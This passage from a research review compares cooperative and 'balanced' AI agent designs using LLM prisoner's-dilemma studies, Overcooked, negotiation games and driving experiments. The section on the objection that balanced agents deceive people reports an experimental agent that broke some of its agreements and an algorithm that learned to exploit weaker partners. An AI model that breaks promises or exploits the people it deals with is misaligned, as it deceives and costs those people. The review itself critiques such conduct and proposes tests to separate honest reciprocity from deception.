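Newer models seem to behave differently in longer games. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), De Melo, Feng and colleagues compared two generations of models over 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The older models were Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, from 2024 and early 2025. The newer ones were Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, reasoning models from late 2025 and early 2026.

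Each model played against scripted partners that varied in three ways:

- **Reputation.** Before the first round, the model learned that a questionnaire had shown its partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner.
- **Strategy.** A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. An extortionate one cooperated just often enough to encourage cooperation while exploiting it.
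- **Emotion.** After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face. A cooperative partner showed joy when both had cooperated and regret after exploiting the model, while a competitive one did the reverse. In a third version, the face stayed neutral.

| Average cooperation | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Generous partner | 74% | 91% |
| Extortionate partner | about 20–27% | 18% |
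| Cooperative reputation | 59% | 62% |
| Competitive reputation | 33% | 42% |
| Cooperative expressions | 55% | no overall effect |
| Competitive expressions | 44% | no overall effect |

The 20–27% range is an estimate, because the 33.4% that De Melo and colleagues report doesn't fit their other averages and is the same number they give for a competitive reputation. The averages for the older models also include human players from an earlier study.

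The newer models averaged 52% to 57% cooperation, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5, so they weren't less cooperative overall. Their cooperation depended more on how the partner played, as expected of a balanced agent. This matches Anwar and Georgalos's finding that GPT-5.2, without a self-interested persona, played much like tit-for-tat with people.

The results may differ from Li and Shirado's because the games differ. A model that works out its own advantage could defect in a single round but cooperate over 20. Comparing model generations also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge, because training and scale changed too. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision but used runs without explanations for the older ones, and asking for explanations can change a model's choices.

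The last round helps separate lasting goodwill from calculation. With generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in that round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a cooperative reputation. If the partner had a competitive reputation, Gemini 3 cooperated more when the partner's expressions were friendly. A team could work with one of these models for weeks and not notice such a difference until the project ends.

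The effect of reputation is also a concern in office use. A model that reads a remark calling a colleague competitive may help her less, even if she behaves like everyone else. A designer who wants reciprocity usually wants the agent to respond to a person's behavior rather than to what others have written about her.

De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does. The newer models always cooperated, but the older ones cooperated only about 60% of the time, so some of their defections were probably failures to understand the payoffs. A game like this can help show whether an agent that defects in a social dilemma is selfish or has misunderstood the payoffs.

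### Settings that the person controls

In all the methods so far, the designer chooses the setting. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) used the cooking game Overcooked to develop behaviour shaping, a method that lets the human partner choose it.

During training, the agent received the usual reward whenever the team delivered a soup, plus a reward or penalty for doing particular jobs itself, such as putting onions in the pot. The weights on these extra rewards changed at random between games, and the agent could observe them, so a single agent learned many ways of playing. After training, a person could set each weight to "encourage" (+1), "neutral" (0) or "discourage" (−1).

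The varied training also seems to have made the agent a better partner. In a first study, 59 people compared it, on neutral settings, with an agent trained only with copies of itself. Teams with the behaviour-shaped agent scored higher in four of five kitchens, and people usually preferred it in those four. In the fifth kitchen, the AI did all the cooking and delivery, so changing its weights didn't give it practice with a varied partner.

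The second study tested the effect of control over the agent's settings. Its 116 participants earned a bonus for each dish and played with three versions of the agent: one whose settings they chose, one whose settings they could see but not change, and one whose settings were hidden. McDonald and Gonzalez compared people's ratings while holding the team's score constant.

People rated the version they controlled as more effective and enjoyable than either of the others. Compared with hidden settings, control raised these ratings by about as much as one extra delivered dish. Controlling the settings didn't make the agent seem any more predictable than just seeing them. People also rated an agent lower when it ignored its settings, and lower still if they had chosen those settings themselves.

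In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even when other settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. Another possibility is that people hadn't played enough rounds to learn which settings scored best.

These settings control which jobs the agent does, not how it weighs its own interest against the person's, because the two don't conflict in this game. The same technique could presumably work with θ, by varying the angle at random during training and letting the agent observe it. But a user who controlled θ could turn off the agent's resistance to being exploited, so an employer might want to set θ and let the user see it but not change it.

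### What to measure

The same setting can produce different behaviour in another task or on another model, so a designer has to test the finished agent. The basic test measures how often the agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated and after its partner has defected. If the partner is scripted to move first and the agent sees the move, the result doesn't depend on what the agent expects the partner to do.

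| Agent | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Usually | Usually |
| Balanced | Usually | Seldom |
| Selfish | Seldom | Seldom |

These patterns apply to a single round. In repeated play, a selfish agent may also return cooperation because it expects to gain later, so the test should end with a round that the agent knows is the last. With 100 games against each partner, a cooperation rate near 50% is accurate to within about ten percentage points.

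A designer can estimate the weight by offering the agent a series of trades. If the agent gives up 10 points to give its partner 30, but not to give her 20, it values her points at between a third and a half of its own, which corresponds to an angle of about 18° to 27°. Repeating the trades with different descriptions of the partner would show whether her reputation changes the weight.

Evaluators should count promises separately and group them by whether the partner kept her side of the agreement. An agent that abandons agreements with reliable partners has a different fault from one that stops helping after a partner lets it down. The wording of the promise also matters. If the agent promises to write five sections on condition that the person writes the other five, it can withdraw without breaking its word if the person doesn't write them.

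The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures people's impressions of how cooperative an agent is. Attig and colleagues validated it in 2026 in three studies with 409 participants. People rate 14 statements, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve," from 1 to 6. The statements cover qualities that make someone easy to work with, including reliability, communication and responsiveness to guidance.

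In one study, 94 students played the cooperative card game Hanabi with another person and with two programs, then rated each partner on a questionnaire. The average rating was 4.1 for the human partner, 3.7 for a program with rules based on human play, and 2.4 for a program that had learned the game by playing with the rule-based one. The questionnaire therefore clearly distinguishes partners people can follow from those they can't. The small gap between the human and the rule-based program is harder to interpret, because participants learned which partner was human before they gave their ratings.

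The scale is a weak measure of balance. Its scores correlated most strongly with how competent people thought the partner was (0.74 on average), and none of its statements covers whether the work was fairly divided. Attig and colleagues' companion scale, on the feeling of being a team, includes three items on the person's own contribution and support. But answers to those items were only loosely related, and their reliability fell below the usual minimum of 0.7 in six of seven conditions. For now, a designer who wants to know whether people contribute more with a balanced agent should count people's actions.

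## Choosing a setting for a task and a relationship

Nobody seems to have compared balanced and cooperative agents in an office, a market or a car, so a designer has to reason from the facts of the job. Six questions cover the facts that matter most in the experiments and models so far. They are in this order because the answers to the first two can show that a balanced agent would have nothing to protect.

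### Six questions for the designer

1. Do the human's interests conflict with those of the agent's principal? If they don't, as when the principal is the user herself, a cooperative agent is the better choice.
2. Who receives what the agent keeps? If nobody does, every point the agent protects is lost to the only person who could have used it, which favours a cooperative agent. If a colleague or a firm receives the points, there is a reason to protect them. Telling the user who that is may also make her less inclined to take them.
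3. Will the two meet again? If they will, and both know it, the agent's willingness to withdraw gives the human a reason to cooperate, which favours balance. If they won't, withdrawal can influence her only if she sees it coming, perhaps because she has met other copies of the same agent.
4. Can the human shirk or exploit the agent? If she can, balance may help. If she is already doing all she can, a balanced agent penalises her for nothing, so it should ask what is wrong before it withdraws.
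5. What harm follows if the agent withholds help? If the harm is serious, the agent should provide a minimum of help whatever the person has done. Suppose an agent mistakes illness for shirking in one job out of fifty, and a failed job costs 100 hours. The mistakes cost two hours per job on average, and balance has to save more than that to be worthwhile.
6. Who are the users? Americans exploited machines more than people in Japan did, so a balanced agent may have less exploitation to prevent in Japan. This is a reason to test with local users, since nobody has compared the two kinds of agent across countries.

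The table applies the questions whose answers differ most to five cases.

| Case | Do interests conflict? | Who receives what the agent keeps? | Will they meet again? | Harm if the agent withholds help | Suggested setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant serving one user | Rarely | Nobody | Yes | Late or unfinished work | Cooperative |
| Partner for negotiation practice | Only within the exercise | Nobody | Yes | Almost none | Whatever the lesson needs |
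| Purchasing agent and supplier | Yes | The buyer | Usually | A lost deal | Balanced |
| Agent sharing compute or staff time | Partly | Other departments | Yes | Delayed projects | Balanced and forgiving |
| Automated car at a merge | Briefly | The car's passengers | Seldom | Possibly a crash | Cooperative on safety, turn-taking on priority |

### An assistant serving one user

A user who leaves eight of the ten sections of the Friday report to her own assistant has delegated the work, and nobody has lost anything. The 2026 experiment supports a cooperative setting here because participants earned more with the cooperative agent and nobody received the agent's points.

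The case for a cooperative agent here is stronger than the case for any setting in the other four examples, but it is based mainly on the payoffs. No office experiment has tested it directly.

The answer changes if an employer provides the assistant and wants the employee to keep writing. The principal is then the employer, whose interests may conflict with the employee's. Even then, reserving certain sections for her is probably better than using an agent that stops when she falls behind, because the report is less likely to go unfinished.

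### A partner for negotiation practice

A learner may want a difficult partner. *Using Cognitive Agents to Train Negotiation Skills* (Stevens, Daamen and colleagues, 2018) uses a game in which two players divide nine points. Each player has a secret minimum, and her profit is her share minus that minimum. If they don't agree, neither gets any points. Before they bargain, each player announces a minimum, which may be false.

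Suppose the learner's true minimum is 2 and the agent's is 3. That leaves four points to share, so an even split of the surplus gives her 4 points and the agent 5, a profit of 2 each. If she claims her minimum is 4, only two points appear to be left to share. She then gets 5 points and a profit of 3, while the agent's profit falls to 1.

Stevens and colleagues programmed a "fair" partner and an "unfair" one. The fair partner aimed for an even split but demanded more when a player's claims were suspiciously high. The unfair partner exaggerated its own minimum and demanded a lot no matter how honest the player was, though it usually accepted a final offer that left it some profit.

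The 21 participants, mostly students, played both agents without knowing how either would respond. They scored about the same with each (12.2 points with the fair agent and 12.5 with the unfair one). They also exaggerated their minimums by about the same amount, 1.17 and 1.24 points, although lying hurt them only with the fair agent. Over 72 rounds they showed no clear improvement.

This is a small study, but it suggests that an agent's readiness to retaliate makes little difference if people don't notice how its responses depend on their actions. It also gives no sign that a fair partner teaches people to be honest.

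Stevens and colleagues then built a third agent that tried to infer the player's strategy and adapt to it. They report that people who trained with it improved at the game. This is modest evidence for using an adaptive partner, but it doesn't show that the learners would bargain better over a salary. When the goal is practice, the designer can let the learner choose a cooperative, balanced or selfish opponent, and can allow bluffing because the learner has agreed to it.

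### A purchasing agent facing a supplier

Wang and colleagues mention agents from the company Pactum that negotiate with human suppliers for the retailer Walmart. The agents close deals in days instead of weeks or months, but that speed doesn't show whether the terms are good for the supplier or whether the supplier deals honestly with the agent.

A fully cooperative agent would be a strange choice for this job. If a part is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the supplier 80 to make, any price between 80 and 100 produces the same joint gain of 20, so an agent that maximises the joint payoff has no reason to prefer a price of 85 to one of 95. The buyer, who is the agent's principal, cares a great deal about that difference.

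A selfish agent would push for 81. This might work once, but a supplier who makes almost nothing on the deal has little reason to hurry an urgent order next month. A balanced agent is therefore better suited to repeated dealings. It looks for a price both sides can accept and responds if the supplier cuts corners.

The evidence for this is mostly theoretical. The closest experiment is Anwar and Georgalos's repeated game, in which people cooperated at high rates with an AI that played much like tit-for-tat. But when players could chat only before the first round, a sizeable part of the AI's play fitted a harsher rule, in which one defection ends cooperation for good. A purchasing agent that treated a late delivery this way would lose good suppliers, so the designer should test how it resumes cooperating after a single failure.

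### An agent sharing compute or staff time

Suppose three departments share 90 hours of a data analyst's time each month, and an AI agent divides them. If the agent grants requests as they come, each department gains by asking for more than it needs. An agent that acts for the whole firm gains nothing from the hours itself, but it has to protect the departments that ask honestly.

A balanced setting is a reasonable choice here. The agent could give each department 30 hours, lend out unused time and reduce later loans to a department that keeps asking for hours it doesn't use. The players in the negotiation game exaggerated just as much when they lost points for it, so the agent should publish this rule and show each department its record.

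The agent also has to keep its dealings with each department separate. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) studied players in several repeated games at once, where events in one game can affect another, in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*. They conclude that reciprocity then needs more forgiveness. For example, if marketing wastes ten hours and the agent becomes stricter with everyone, engineering may retaliate for a penalty it didn't deserve. Keeping a separate record for each department would prevent this on the agent's side, though people in different departments may still discuss how the agent treats them.

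There is little evidence specific to this case. *Team cooperation dynamics in mixed-motive teams*, a research project's web page, describes an online game in which players could take personal rewards that drained a shared resource. Teams whose members started with similar motives cooperated more steadily. In teams whose motives stayed at odds, players eventually distrusted even the cooperative members. The page gives no figures and reports no comparison of balanced and cooperative agents.

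### An automated car at a merge

A car that always gives way at a merge encourages other drivers to push in. Each driver meets that car only once, but if every car in a fleet runs the same software, drivers may learn how the whole fleet behaves.

The threat of retaliation that usually supports reciprocity is also weak on the road. A car can't punish a driver by risking a collision, and a driver who knows that it will brake can force her way in. The car should always avoid a crash, but when there is room it can still follow a fixed rule about who goes first, such as letting one vehicle in and then taking its turn.

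#### The driving experiment

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested how driving assistance affects this kind of turn-taking. The 300 participants worked in pairs, driving small robot cars over the internet from opposite ends of a single-lane road. Each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the other end quickly, and nothing if the trip took more than 30 seconds. Leaving the road to give way cut a car's speed by 75%.

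Each pair played ten rounds, so the drivers could take turns giving way. Some drove manually, while others had cars that braked automatically before an obstacle, steered around it, or did both. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | One driver gave way, no messages | Took turns, no messages | Took turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
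| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

With automatic braking, drivers had more time to decide and gave way more often. With automatic steering, they drove straight at each other and relied on the cars to swerve at the last moment. They rarely sent messages and never took turns.

The payoffs explain much of this. Let *b* be what a driver earns on a clear road, *c* what she loses by giving way, and *c*\* what she loses when the car swerves automatically. Without steering assistance, two drivers who both go straight crash and earn nothing. With assistance, each earns *b* − *c*\*. If *c*\* is no larger than *c*, going straight is at least as good as giving way whatever the other driver does. Taking turns would earn each driver *b* − *c*/2 on average, which is better than both going straight only if *c*\* is more than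 half of *c*.

Drivers with automatic steering earned the most in this game, even though reciprocity disappeared. Among pairs who could send messages, they averaged 65.4 cents a round, compared with 55.8 cents for manual drivers. They also earned more than the drivers who took turns.

Payoffs don't fully explain how drivers behaved. When the cars braked and steered automatically, drivers took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, even though taking turns would have paid best. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people stopped seeing the road as a problem to solve together.

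The effect may also outlast the assistance. When the experimenters switched off automatic steering for 15 pairs after five rounds, drivers didn't give way significantly more often. This doesn't show that the effect lasts, because a modest increase could easily have gone undetected with so few pairs.

In a follow-up with 240 people, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) compared robot cars on a physical track with virtual cars (*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*). With automatic steering, turn-taking was again absent, in both settings and whether or not the drivers could send messages.

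Humans drove both cars in these experiments, so the experiments test assistance rather than the disposition of an AI partner. They are fairly good evidence that software can remove people's reasons to coordinate with each other. The evidence for choosing between a balanced and a cooperative car is only indirect, such as the finding that people drive slightly less cooperatively around automated cars.

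### Options that may avoid the choice

A designer may be able to get more even contributions without giving the agent any interest of its own.

One way is to leave the human a share of the work. In the target-collecting game, considerate agents did this with no obvious loss of output. In the driving experiment, people gave way more when the assistance left the decision to them and almost never when it decided for them. But automatic braking also delayed the drivers, so leaving people a decision can slow them down. Nobody has tested whether a reserved share works as well as a balanced agent for people who would rather do nothing.

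A designer could also have the agent state its conditions for cooperation in advance. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) first paired people with a learning algorithm that couldn't send messages, and the two sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. In a later study with 66 people, cooperation doubled when the algorithm could announce its plans and respond to its partner's proposals.

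The messages included threats and praise as well as plans, so the study doesn't show that stating conditions made the difference. Anwar and Georgalos's results give some reason to doubt that it did. When people could chat only before a game, one in five of their statements set out a rule for the rounds ahead. When they could chat before every round, only about 3% did, yet they cooperated just as much. A simple agreement to cooperate may be enough. To find out, experimenters would have to compare the same agent with and without stated conditions, which they don't seem to have done.

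Letting the user set the agent's conduct is the least tested of the three options for this purpose. People liked choosing which jobs an agent did in a cooking game, but its interests never conflicted with theirs. This option also doesn't help people who deal with an agent that someone else controls. If a buyer sets its purchasing agent to drive a hard bargain, the supplier has no say in that choice.

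### The objection that balanced agents deceive people

The balanced agent in the 2026 experiment broke 9.6% of its agreements. If it couldn't tell which participants were about to cheat, it defected on someone who kept their word in about 4% of agreements. Over ten rounds, that is roughly one loss of 3.6 yuan for every three participants.

This would be worse in a product, because the firm that owns the agent would gain from the broken promise and someone outside the firm would lose by it. The firm could also call the agent "fair" while setting it to take as much as people will tolerate. Wang and colleagues present occasional broken promises as part of the human-like behaviour that may make the balanced agent effective, which could encourage designers to copy the wrong feature.

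The best reply is that an agent can reciprocate without making a false promise. If it offers help on stated conditions, it can withdraw that help without breaking its word if those conditions aren't met. Anwar and Georgalos found that their AI followed the rule it stated. Crandall and colleagues' algorithm usually carried out the plans it proposed, and did so more reliably than people did.

This reply works well when the agent can see what the person has done before it acts. In the 2026 game, where both sides chose at once, an agent that had agreed to cooperate could protect itself only by breaking its promise. An honest agent in that position would have to accept the risk or decline to promise. In real work, the designer can often avoid the problem by splitting the job into small steps. If the person and the agent take turns writing sections, neither can lose more than one section's work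 before finding out the other has stopped.

No experiment found so far separates reciprocity from broken promises. The balanced agent in 2026 combined them, while the two studies of agents that mostly kept their word had no promise-breaking version for comparison. A direct test would need three agents with the same persona and style of message:

- one that always helps
- one that withdraws help only when its stated conditions allow it
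- one that withdraws in the same cases and also breaks some promises at random

If people cooperated with the second agent as much as with the third, designers would have no reason to deceive them. If people cooperated more with the third, designers would have to decide whether the extra cooperation justified the deception. It's hard to see how a firm could defend such deception to its users.

Making an agent honest addresses only half of the objection, because it can keep every promise and still serve its owner at other people's expense. Crandall and colleagues' algorithm learned to exploit weaker partners, and one plan it could openly propose was "I get the higher payoff." The designer therefore also has to disclose whom the agent works for and limit how much more weight it gives to its owner's payoff than to the other person's.

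### A pilot with numbers

The evidence for most of these cases is indirect, so a small experiment on the actual task is a sensible next step. The simplest pilot compares two settings of the same agent, with people randomly assigned to each. Each person should use only one setting, because habits from the first could carry over to the second, as may have happened when the robot cars lost their automatic steering.

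To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold, a designer needs about 16/*d*² people in each group.

| Difference to detect | *d* | People per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.5 | 64 |
| Estimated gap between balanced and cooperative agents in 2026, labelled as machines | 0.41 | about 95 |
| Small | 0.2 | 400 |
| Estimated gap in 2026, unlabelled | 0.12 | about 1,100 |

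The two estimates for 2026 are approximate because they come from subtracting the published effect sizes. They suggest that a pilot with 64 people per setting could easily miss an effect like the one in the labelled versions.

A test with teams needs more participants, because teammates influence one another. The designer can multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people in a team and ρ is the correlation between teammates' results. With five people per team and a correlation of 0.1, the sample rises from 64 people per setting to about 90.

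#### What to report

A pilot should measure at least how much people cooperate, the joint payoff, the human's own payoff and how the work is split. A hypothetical pilot of the Friday report shows why one measure isn't enough.

Suppose each finished section is worth 10 points to the firm, which gives 5 of them to the employee as a bonus. Writing each section takes time she values at 4 points.

| Average per report | Cooperative agent | Balanced agent |
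|---|---|---|
| Sections the employee writes | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Sections the agent writes | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Employee's share of the finished work | 20% | 48% |
| Employee's own payoff | 42 | 29.6 |
| Joint payoff if the agent's sections cost nothing | 92 | 77.6 |
| Joint payoff if a colleague spends 6 points checking each agent section | 44 | 47.6 |

The balanced agent does better on cooperation and on the split of work. It does worse on the employee's own payoff, because she does more than twice as much writing for a slightly smaller bonus. The joint payoff depends on the cost of checking the agent's sections, which is unrelated to her behaviour. If the sections need no checking, the cooperative agent is clearly better for the firm and the employee together. The balanced agent is better for them only when checking costs more than 4.8 points a section.

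The averages also don't show how bad the worst outcomes are. With the balanced agent, reports are missing an average of 0.4 sections, which could mean that one report in ten is missing four. Such failures may matter more to the firm than a few points of joint payoff, so the designer should report how often the job fails altogether.

A sample large enough for one measure can be too small for another. If the number of sections that employees write has a standard deviation of 2.5, the difference of 2.6 sections is very large (*d* = 1.04), and 64 people per setting are more than enough to detect it. Reports also vary in quality, so the joint payoff might have a standard deviation of 15 points. The balanced agent's lead of 3.6 points would then be only *d* = 0.24, and detecting it would take about 280 people per setting. With 64, the pilot would probably show that employees write more with the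 balanced agent, but not whether the firm gains from using it.
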